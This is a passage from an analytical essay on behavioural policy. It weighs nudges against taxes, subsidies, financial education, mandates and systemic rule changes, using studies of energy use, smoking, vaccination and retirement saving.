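The vaccination figure is the least reliable, because only nine estimates of the price elasticity were available and some very successful nudges raise the average. The median nudge raised vaccinations by 18 per cent, which would be equivalent to a subsidy of about 56 per cent.

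List and colleagues found signs of publication bias here too, in the studies of electricity, cigarettes and vaccination. They corrected for it by giving more weight to results that were not statistically significant. This barely changed most of their estimates, but it greatly reduced the estimated benefits of cigarette nudges.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied a harsher correction to 144 results from studies of energy use, recycling and similar behaviour. Before correction, the average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, both overall and for energy alone. After correction, it was zero overall and almost zero for energy. The uncorrected effect on energy may be similar to the 4.75 per cent cut, which is also about 0.09 standard deviations if the standard deviation of households'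 electricity use is half the average.

Nearly all of that correction came from one model, which uses the difference in results between small and large studies to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this type, the average was 0.06, and the data were almost equally consistent with no effect and a real one. Small studies may also report larger effects because their organisers took more trouble with each household. The 11 per cent may well be too high, but the dispute over methods makes it hard to say by how much.

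### Value per dollar and value in total

To compare benefits, List and colleagues divide what a policy is worth to people by what it costs the government. Their main estimates assume that nudges correct mistakes. On this assumption, if a letter has the same effect as an 11 per cent price rise, households had been overvaluing each kilowatt-hour by 11 per cent of its 13-cent price, or about 1.4 cents. They add 19 cents for the climate damage each kilowatt-hour does, so each one saved is worth 20.4 cents. The average nudge saves a household about 520 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $106, and costs about $54 to deliver, so a public dollar brings roughly $2 of benefit.

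The next table shows the published returns, along with the total gain from the best nudge and from the best tax or subsidy. The totals are per person or household per year, starting from a market with no taxes or subsidies.

| Market | Benefit per public dollar spent on nudges | Total gain, nudge | Total gain, tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $2.03 | $104 | $744 |
| Water | $2.33 | $23 | $26 |
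| Alcohol | $4.38 | $196 | $278 |
| Cigarettes | $19.95 | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccination | $62.14 | $28 | $61 |

The best electricity tax does about seven times as much good as the best nudge because most of the problem is pollution. The nudge corrects a mistake of 1.4 cents, but households still ignore 19 cents of harm from pollution. The tax covers both by adding about 20 cents to the price. Harford compares nudges to draught excluders, which repay their cost many times over but won't warm a house as much as double glazing.

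The ratio of seven is less certain than the ranking. A tax of 20 cents would raise the price of electricity by about 150 per cent, far more than the changes researchers usually study. List and colleagues assume that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so households would use 69 per cent less. If each 1 per cent rise in price instead cut use by a constant 0.45 per cent, consumption would fall by about a third and the tax would be worth roughly $460, still more than four times the gain from the nudge. The totals also leave out the cost of delivering the nudge, so the comparison overstates the nudge's net benefit.

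The value placed on the damage matters even more. The 19 cents is based on $181 of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide, which implies emissions of about a kilogram per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a coal-fired power station produces. List and colleagues also tried $51 a tonne, which American agencies have used, and found that taxes still beat nudges. But at that value the damage is about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax does less than three times as much good as the nudge, and the nudge yields about $35 of benefit for the $54 it costs.

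### Two smokers

Cigarettes are the exception because smokers differ in how much they overvalue them. By the same method, smokers overvalue a pack by an average of $2.25, while the harm to other people is 68 cents a pack. Suppose one smoker makes no mistake and another overvalues each pack by $4.50. Ideally, the first would act as if a pack cost 68 cents more, and the second as if it cost $5.18 more. The table shows how far each remains from that ideal under different policies. A negative figure means the policy has pushed the person too far. As with the warning labels on drinks, the average squared gap measures the resulting harm.

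| Policy | First smoker's gap | Second smoker's gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.68 | $5.18 | 13.6 |
| Tax of $2.93 | −$2.25 | $2.25 | 5.1 |
| Nudge that removes each person's mistake | $0.68 | $0.68 | 0.5 |
| Nudge that affects both equally | −$1.57 | $2.93 | 5.5 |

A tax charges both smokers the same, so even the best tax is too high for the first and too low for the second. A nudge that removes each person's mistake works for both, and leaves only the small harm to others uncorrected. In *Judging Nudging* (2023), List, Rodemeier and colleagues derived the general rule that a nudge of this kind beats the best tax when the standard deviation of people's mistakes is larger than the harm to others. For these two smokers, the standard deviation is $2.25 and the harm is 68 cents. For electricity, the harm is much larger than the standard deviation.

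Even for cigarettes, the result does not support more nudging in the United States today. The average American tax is $3.01 a pack, close to the $3.00 that List and colleagues calculate to be best. They estimate that, at the current tax, another nudge would push smoking below the best level and leave smokers and everyone else worse off by a total of about $6 per smoker per year.

### If there was no mistake

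The last row of the table shows why the result for cigarettes is fragile. A nudge that affects both smokers equally has the same average effect as one that removes each smoker's mistake, but it does slightly worse than the tax. A planner can't tell from sales figures alone which of these nudges she has. The labels that Allcott and colleagues tested did not work best on the people who were most mistaken.

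The assumption matters most if people were not mistaken at all. Suppose that warnings simply shame smokers into buying 14 per cent fewer packs, or about 36 a year. If those packs were worth between $8 and $10.25 to them and cost $8 each, smokers lose an average of about $1.12 a pack, or $41 a year, while other people gain 68 cents a pack, or about $25. The fall in smoking, which List and colleagues value at $104 per smoker, would then cause a net loss of $16 per smoker, before counting the cost of the warnings.

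The case for nudging households to use less electricity, by contrast, depends mainly on the harm to others and hardly at all on anyone's biases. If households had made no mistake, a nudge that cut their use by the same amount would cost them about $4 in lost comfort and convenience, and would save everyone else about $99 on the higher estimate of climate damage.

List and colleagues acknowledge that data on behaviour cannot show what share of a mistake a nudge removes. As a check, they repeated their calculations with estimates from Allcott and colleagues' experiments, in which fuel-economy labels removed about 44 per cent of the average mistake and drink labels about 17 per cent. Taxes and subsidies still did more good than nudges in the same four markets, and cigarette taxes now did more good than cigarette nudges as well. They add that allowing for nudges that affect the wrong people would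 favour taxes further.

These checks make the preference for taxes more convincing, but they still assume that people are mistaken. If a nudge removes only part of a mistake, the method implies a larger total mistake. If nudges remove 17 per cent of it, smokers must be overvaluing an $8 pack by $2.25 / 0.17, or about $13, and the estimated benefits of both nudges and taxes rise. This will not reassure anyone who doubts that smokers are mistaken. They should also doubt the best tax, since about $2.30 of its $3.00 is meant to correct the supposed mistake. The 2023 version also considered nudges that deceive people and found that the ranking of nudges and taxes often stayed the same, but the higher-ranked policy may still do no good.

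Some evidence supports the assumption. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people are more susceptible to a nudge when it favours an option they already wanted. We should expect this if nudges often help people carry out their own intentions. The finding doesn't show what share of the people who respond to a cigarette warning wanted to smoke less, or how much they gain from smoking less.

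### Asking people what a nudge is worth

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, found a way to value a nudge without first deciding who was mistaken. They studied home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours and suggest ways to reduce it. Two households could each save $5 on gas after reading the letter, and the gas company's records would be identical even if only one of them was better off. One might learn that its heating comes on while everyone is out, and lose nothing by changing the timer. The other might feel guilty and sit in the cold, giving up comfort worth $6.

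The study covered about 20,000 gas customers in New York State, half of whom received up to four reports over one winter. The last report came with a survey that asked them to choose, for example, between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque with four more reports. Anyone who chose the $9 cheque valued the reports at $1 or more. Other questions let people show that they would pay to stop the reports. The company acted on the answers, so customers had a reason to answer honestly.

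On average, households would pay about $2.80 for a second year of energy reports, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. A fifth would pay at least $9, but 34 per cent preferred not to receive them even for free. Households also gave up about $2.10 in money, time, comfort and peace of mind to save energy. After counting this $2.10, the price of sending the reports and the benefit to the environment, Allcott and Kessler estimated a gain of 77 cents per household. An evaluation that ignored the $2.10 would have reported $2.87, almost four times as much. They calculated that, across all energy report programmes run by early 2017, the same omission might overstate the gains by $620 million.

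The 77 cents isn't directly comparable with List and colleagues' $104, which concerns electricity, covers many kinds of nudge and leaves out the cost of delivery. But Allcott and Kessler's method comes closer to Thaler and Sunstein's standard, because the people who received the nudge decided what it was worth to them.

Asking households what they would pay for the reports has its own weakness, because people who misjudge their energy use may also misjudge the value of letters about it. Allcott and Kessler reply, in a 2016 draft, that the households had already received the reports for a year. Their answers still depended partly on the wording of the survey. When it reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours, they would pay 69 cents less. The reminder may have brought a real drawback to mind, since heavy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel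 guilty. Or their valuations, like valuations of mugs, may simply have varied with the presentation.

A third of customers would prefer not to receive the reports. The draft suggests that sending them only to people who ask would do little good, because too few would sign up. Allcott and Kessler propose using past recipients' answers to predict which households would benefit most, and sending the reports to those households by default. They estimate that this would double the gain. An employer could similarly ask recruits what they think of their contribution rate after a year in the pension plan, and use the answers to set different defaults for later recruits according to their age and pay.

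## Which remedies a documented bias can support

Defaults that vary with age and pay are still defaults, and premise 6 of the employer's argument was that no other remedy is better than a default. The employer could instead inform her recruits, make them choose, teach them about saving or let them bind themselves in advance. A government could subsidise saving or make it compulsory. Evidence that people have present bias or procrastinate doesn't favour any one of these remedies, because each depends on different assumptions about what people want.

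### Seven ways to raise retirement saving

| Remedy | In a pension plan | What the planner must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A letter showing what savings could grow to | Some recruits don't know this |
| Required choice | A yes or no before the first payday | Recruits are putting off a decision they could make |
| Boost | A lesson on how savings and debts grow | Recruits can learn the skill and want to |
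| Commitment device | A promise to save part of future pay rises | Those who sign want to be held to their plans |
| Default | Enrolment at 6 per cent of pay unless they opt out | 6 per cent suits most of those who will do nothing |
| Subsidy | A government top-up on contributions | How much people undervalue saving, and how much they differ |
| Mandate | Compulsory contributions | Saving is right for nearly everyone, including those who object |

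Premise 5, that the gain exceeds the cost, applies to all seven remedies. Premise 3, that a planner can tell what people would choose if they made no errors, matters much less for the first four, because the recruits themselves decide whether to save.

A letter explaining the pension plan requires the fewest assumptions. Even someone who chooses as consistently as the rational-choice model assumes may not know how her plan works, so an employer can justify telling her without showing that anybody is biased. But the employer must still decide what to emphasise. Saving $1,200 a year costs about $23 a week, and at 5 per cent interest it grows to roughly $145,000 after 40 years. A letter that mentions only the $145,000 will probably attract more savers. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2016) cites a study in which 80 per cent of people said they would probably have a cancer test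 when it was described as cutting their risk of dying by about a third. Only 53 per cent said so when the same benefit was described as a fall from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

Requiring a choice deals with procrastination, and the employer doesn't need to know which answer is right. It also makes every recruit think about pensions in a busy first week. Some recruits will still hand in a blank form, so the employer needs a default, though it will apply to far fewer people.

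Save More Tomorrow, the scheme in which employees promise to save part of their future pay rises, also leaves the decision to them. In the original programme, a consultant first discussed savings plans with employees and offered the scheme only to those reluctant to take his advice. Among people who said they couldn't afford a pay cut now, 79 per cent joined. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig class the scheme as a nudge that exploits a bias, because people with present bias find it easy to give up money they won't receive until next year. An employer who relies on the promise is favouring their plans over their later wish to spend the money. The scheme also doesn't help people who don't realise they have a problem.

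An employer who uses a default has to choose a contribution rate for everyone who does nothing. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe one plan with a default of 3 per cent of pay, where 28 per cent of employees ended up at that rate. In another plan, the default was 6 per cent and 49 per cent of employees ended up at it. An employer who can place about half her staff at 6 per cent needs some reason to think that rate suits them better than 3 or 10 per cent.

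Like a cigarette tax, a savings subsidy is the same for everyone, even though people's mistakes differ. In the β, δ model, a top-up of 11 per cent offsets a β of 0.9, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. Someone with a β of 0.7 would need a top-up of 43 per cent. Someone with no present bias needs none, and might save too much if the government offered one. A subsidy also does little for people who never get round to filling in the form. Many employees already pass up matching contributions from their employers.

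### Conly's case for compulsion

Compulsory saving reaches the people whom the other remedies miss. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends mandates and bans in *Against Autonomy*. Sunstein (2026) calls the book superb in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, although Conly wants to go much further than he does. She argues that people often choose bad means to their own ends. If somebody wants a comfortable old age but fails to save for it, leaving her free to fail does not help her get what she wants. On this view, the freedom to opt out that makes a nudge acceptable to libertarians is a defect, because some of the people who opt out will be making the mistake that the nudge was meant to prevent.

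Conly defends a mandate only if it serves people's own long-term ends, works, has benefits that exceed its costs and is the most efficient way to get the result. These conditions are close to premises 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the planner needs much better evidence for premise 3 to justify a mandate than to justify a default. For example, a recruit who owes money on a credit card at 20 per cent interest will be about $150 worse off after a year if she puts $1,000 into a pension that earns 5 per cent instead of paying off the card. She can opt out of a default but not of a mandate. The government could exempt people with high-interest debts, but it would then have to check everybody's debts and allow for other good reasons not to save.

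Conly's argument is most persuasive where almost nobody has a good reason to refuse, as with seat belts, and less persuasive for a particular contribution rate. A government could partly address this by requiring a low rate from everyone and setting a higher one as the default.

### Teaching people to choose

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, argue that policymakers who use behavioural science should consider boosts as well as nudges. Boosts are meant to improve people's competence rather than change their behaviour directly.

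Their favourite examples concern statistics. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 per cent of cases but gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Many people, including doctors, greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. The chance is easier to work out with whole numbers of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 99 test positive. So only 8 of the 107 people with positive results are ill, or about 7 per cent.

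A doctor who explains a result this way gives her patient a short-term boost. Teaching the patient to convert percentages into whole numbers is a long-term boost, because she can use the skill again without the doctor. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing long-term boosts from nudges by whether the effect lasts after the intervention ends. People keep a skill after the lessons stop, but the cafeteria's customers will presumably go back to eating cake once the director returns it to the front.

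Dold (2023), reviewing *Escaping Paternalism*, points out that boosts don't require knowledge of people's true preferences, because they aren't meant to produce a particular choice. For example, an employer could teach recruits to divide 72 by an interest rate, which gives roughly the number of years a sum takes to double. Savings at 6 per cent double in about 12 years, and an unpaid credit-card debt at 18 per cent doubles in about 4. One recruit might use the rule to decide to join the pension plan, and another to decide to clear her card first. The employer doesn't have to know which choice is right for each of them.

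Boosts require people to be able and willing to learn. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, accepts that nudging is likely to be more efficient when they are not. He also reports a dispute over financial education. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that it has limited success at best, while others find better results when people learn simple rules just before they need them. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi tested a lesson on compound interest and found that people learned from it but did not make better decisions overall.

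Hertwig says that if financial education fails to raise retirement saving, the case for defaults is stronger. But saving is a poor measure of whether the education worked, because it may lead some recruits to pay off their debts first. The consistency test that Ambuehl and his colleagues used is a better measure for a boost like this.

Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, argue that the choice between boosts and nudges depends on the setting, because the two work through different mechanisms. A new recruit decides once whether to join the pension plan, with many other things on her mind, so a lesson has little time to work. But she decides every month how much of her credit-card bill to pay, so a skill could be worth much more to her there.

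### Changing the rules instead

In 2003 the behavioural economist George Loewenstein co-wrote the paper that argued for asymmetric paternalism. Twenty years later, in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, he and the psychologist Nick Chater concluded that they and many colleagues had been looking for remedies in the wrong place (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023). They distinguish "i-frame" policies, which help individuals choose better within existing rules, from "s-frame" policies, which change the rules, institutions or prices. They later restated the argument with Connolly. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction as the difference between changing how the players behave and changing the rules of the game.

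Retirement saving is one of Chater and Loewenstein's main examples. Until the 1980s, they write, most American companies offered pensions that paid a predictable amount, usually linked to an employee's final salary. Companies then found it cheaper and less risky to offer accounts in which employees made their own contributions and investment decisions. Half of American families now have no retirement savings. Australia once had even lower retirement savings than the United States, but it made contributions compulsory and banned almost all early withdrawals, and is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. Chater and Loewenstein know of no reason to think that Americans became more present biased in the 1980s, or that Australians became less so afterwards. They conclude that present bias is an implausible explanation of the American shortfall.

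This shows that rules matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out present bias as part of the explanation. Even if the bias stayed constant, it could do little harm while employers saved on people's behalf and a lot once they stopped. Chater and Loewenstein say something similar when they describe workplace and state pensions as institutions that help to overcome the preference for immediate rewards. Their better point is that a bias in individuals doesn't have to be treated at the level of individuals.

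They also argue that once some employers had stopped funding pensions, competition forced their rivals to follow to keep costs down. If that is right, a law that applied to every firm could help without anyone claiming to know what each worker would choose. But a worker who fully valued a pension would accept lower pay to get one, so a firm that offered it would be at little disadvantage. The argument is therefore strongest if workers undervalued their pensions, or if firms could no longer afford to bear the risk. The first of these conditions relies on premise 2 again.

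The Australian comparison also doesn't prove that larger balances make people better off. Australia's system would usually refuse an early withdrawal to someone who had lost her job and needed the money.

Chater and Loewenstein worry more generally that researchers choose to study remedies that are easy to test. An economist can send different letters to thousands of randomly chosen taxpayers, but can rarely give half a country a different pension system. If governments demand randomised trials before they act, they will tend to favour remedies that suit such trials. And a remedy can do very well in a trial without achieving much. In a Swiss study, over 85 per cent of households whose supplier put them on a more expensive green electricity tariff by default stayed on it for years. But Chater and Loewenstein point out that the supplier mostly moved existing green power from other customers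 to these households, and didn't generate more.

### Whether nudges weaken support for stronger policy

Nudges would be more harmful if they also made stronger policies less likely. Loewenstein tested this with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in survey experiments. In one, 59 per cent of people supported raising taxes to expand Social Security, the American state pension, when asked about it first. Only 41 per cent supported it when they could first approve automatic enrolment in workplace pensions. Among graduates of a public policy school, support fell from 64 to 54 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

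Some of this fall could be reasonable, because a voter who believes that automatic enrolment will solve most of the problem has less reason to pay higher taxes. But people seem to overestimate what nudges do. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the researchers' account of the project, reports that even people with policymaking experience thought the nudges would do more for saving and for the climate than the corresponding economic policies. In a later experiment, 60 per cent of people who had first considered a default for green electricity supported a carbon tax. Among those also told that the default would have little effect, 72 per cent supported the tax, while support for the default itself was almost the same.

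Other studies find such displacement. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic remedies compete for people's limited attention, even though a government could adopt both. In their experiments, people who had read about individual remedies suggested more such remedies and held individuals more responsible for the problem. But a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for policy only slightly.

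Ghasemi and colleagues found no such effect. In their first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia rated ten climate policies. Some participants saw mostly individual measures and others mostly government ones. In the second, 624 members of the Australian public either rated only individual measures, rated only government ones or took a science quiz. The kinds of measures people rated did not affect how strongly they supported government action in either experiment. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Americans may be more inclined to treat the two kinds of remedy as rivals. The task may also matter, since rating a list of lifestyle changes is less like what a politician does than approving a specific nudge and then deciding whether a tax is still necessary.

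Sunstein replied to this line of criticism in November 2026, answering critics such as Trevor Jackson, who complained in the *New York Review of Books* that governments displayed calorie counts while doing nothing meaningful about climate change or inequality. Sunstein says that nobody thinks nudging is all a government should do. People can support both graphic warnings and stiff taxes on cigarettes, or both fuel-economy labels and fuel-economy standards. From 2009 to 2012, he headed the White House office that reviews regulations. The administration issued over 2,000 regulations in that time, the vast majority of which didn't involve nudges. He says there is "no reliable evidence" that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and that he has never seen it happen in North America or Europe.

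Sunstein is right that he and Thaler see nudges as an addition to other policies, and Chater and Loewenstein accept that many leading advocates share this view. But some politicians have hoped nudges could do more. Chater and Loewenstein quote David Cameron, who said the year before he became British prime minister that behavioural economics could achieve what "all the bullying and all the information" from government could not.

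Sunstein goes too far on displacement. Randomised experiments, including one with households in Japan, have found that individual remedies can reduce people's stated support for stronger ones. This is reliable evidence about opinions in some settings, though Ghasemi and colleagues' results show that the effect doesn't occur in every setting. His case is stronger for actual laws, because none of these studies shows that a government dropped a tax or mandate because of a nudge. His 2,000 regulations don't settle the matter either, since nobody knows how many there would have been without nudges.

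Chater and Loewenstein also point to companies that promote individual remedies while lobbying against regulation. In 2004 nearly 300,000 people used a calculator from the oil company BP to work out their carbon footprints. This is good evidence that companies see an advantage in such campaigns, but weaker evidence that they work. As *A reply to Luc Bovens*, a defence of boosts, observes, laws that restrict companies have to be fought for, so even a small loss of public support could matter.

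The risk seems manageable. Raimi (2022) argues that governments can avoid displacement if they promote behaviour that has a large effect and relates to the policies they want, describe that effect accurately, and present the behaviour as a step towards a larger goal. An employer who enrols recruits at 3 per cent could tell them that this alone won't pay for a comfortable retirement.

### Going round a person's judgement

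Two new employees each save 6 per cent of their pay and are glad of it. One read the employer's letter and signed up. The other never opened the letter and is in the plan because her employer enrolled her by default, expecting her not to opt out. If only welfare matters, the two cases are equally good. Someone who also cares whether people run their own lives may still object to the second, because the employer got her to save without engaging her judgement.

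Hertwig notes that for people who hold this view, gains in efficiency may not make up for errors that arise because someone never actively decided. Thaler and Sunstein can partly reply that a recruit who stays out of an opt-in plan because she never opened the letter hasn't used her judgement either. The objection is therefore a reason to ask people what they want, where practical, but not to prefer the old default.

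Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment. The objection applies mainly to the second kind, because a reminder gives people something to think about. But a message can look educative and still depend on a bias. Thaler and Sunstein once suggested telling householders that they would lose $350 a year by not saving energy, which they expected to work better than saying they would gain $350 by saving it. Both versions state the same fact, so any extra effect of the first comes from its framing rather than from added information.

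An architectural nudge, such as a default, can also inform people. Many of the recruits Madrian and Shea studied seem to have taken the default contribution rate as their employer's advice. A recruit who stays at 6 per cent for that reason has used her judgement, though she depends on the advice being good. An employer can help by explaining how it chose the figure.

*Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging* (Schubert, 2017) reports that most people in surveys prefer educative nudges. In one study in Sweden and the United States, a majority accepted the nudges described to them, but a majority also thought most of the nudges intruded on freedom of choice. Other research finds that people judge a nudge largely by whether they like its goal and the politicians behind it. Public approval of a nudge is therefore weak evidence that people approve of the method.

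### Telling people about the nudge

An obvious remedy for secrecy is to disclose the nudge. Critics might expect the nudge to stop working once people know about it, and defenders might hope that disclosure makes people feel more in control. Behavioural Public Policy Blog's *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (2026) describes an experiment by Robin Cuypers and colleagues that tested both ideas. They asked 1,916 people to choose a dish from a restaurant menu. For most participants, the menu drew attention to the sustainable dishes by framing them, calling them "chef's choice" and showing sustainability scores. Some of them also read one of four messages, which told them that the menu was designed to influence them, what it was meant to achieve, how it worked, or all three.

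The nudge led more people to choose a sustainable dish but also made them feel slightly less autonomous. None of the four messages had a significant effect on either dish choice or feelings of autonomy. Schubert, summarising earlier studies, reports that disclosure weakens most nudges somewhat but doesn't eliminate their effect. On either account, a planner can't defend keeping a nudge secret by saying that disclosure would make it useless.

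The experiment gives less support to the idea that disclosing a nudge restores people's sense of control. It also measured only how people felt about an imaginary meal. People can feel entirely free while a hidden nudge determines what they eat, so feeling autonomous is poor evidence of being autonomous. Since the nudge included sustainability scores, some diners may simply have been acting on new information.

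Thaler and Sunstein propose that governments should never adopt a policy they would be unwilling or unable to defend in public. Disclosure of this kind also lets journalists, opposition parties and more attentive recruits object on behalf of an inattentive recruit, even though it wouldn't make her think about her pension. It doesn't require a notice on every menu.

### Officials with biases and interests

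Public scrutiny matters because officials can be as biased and self-interested as anyone else. Schubert argues that politics may even make biases worse. A shopper who buys a bad kettle soon finds out and loses money, but a single vote almost never changes an election, so a voter has little reason to correct a comforting false belief. Politicians who want to be re-elected may then find it easier to exploit such beliefs than to challenge them.

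In Rizzo and Whitman's version of the argument, as Dold's review describes it, officials may be overconfident or notice only evidence that suits them, and groups with money or strong moral views may capture their policies. Rizzo and Whitman also fear that when a mild measure disappoints, officials will move on to harsher ones. Dold finds the worry about interest groups convincing but notes that the case for a slippery slope is mainly theoretical.

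Officials may also have a reason to leave a bias alone. In *Nudge versus Boost* (2020), Hertwig and Ryall model policymakers who could remove a bias permanently and at no cost, but whose goals may differ from those of the people they nudge. Hertwig explains that such policymakers may prefer a default, even when removing the bias would be better for everyone in the short run, so that they can use the bias again later. For example, a government that taught everyone to question defaults could no longer rely on them to raise organ donation. Hertwig says it is unclear how far this applies to real policymakers.

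Thaler and Sunstein argue that because officials make mistakes, nudges are preferable to mandates, since people can opt out of a bad nudge. But being able to opt out does little to protect people who would keep any default. Suppose a minister under pressure from the finance industry chooses a default pension fund that charges 1.5 per cent a year, when an otherwise identical fund charges 0.1 per cent. Someone who stays in the default with $20,000 pays $280 a year more in fees than they would in the other fund.

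A boost is safer in this respect, since a bad lesson on saving mostly wastes people's time. Somebody still has to choose what to teach, though, and a fund manager who pays for the course may say little about fees. A government can make a default easier to leave by requiring providers to write to savers every year with the fee in dollars, the cost of the cheapest similar fund and a single box to tick to switch.
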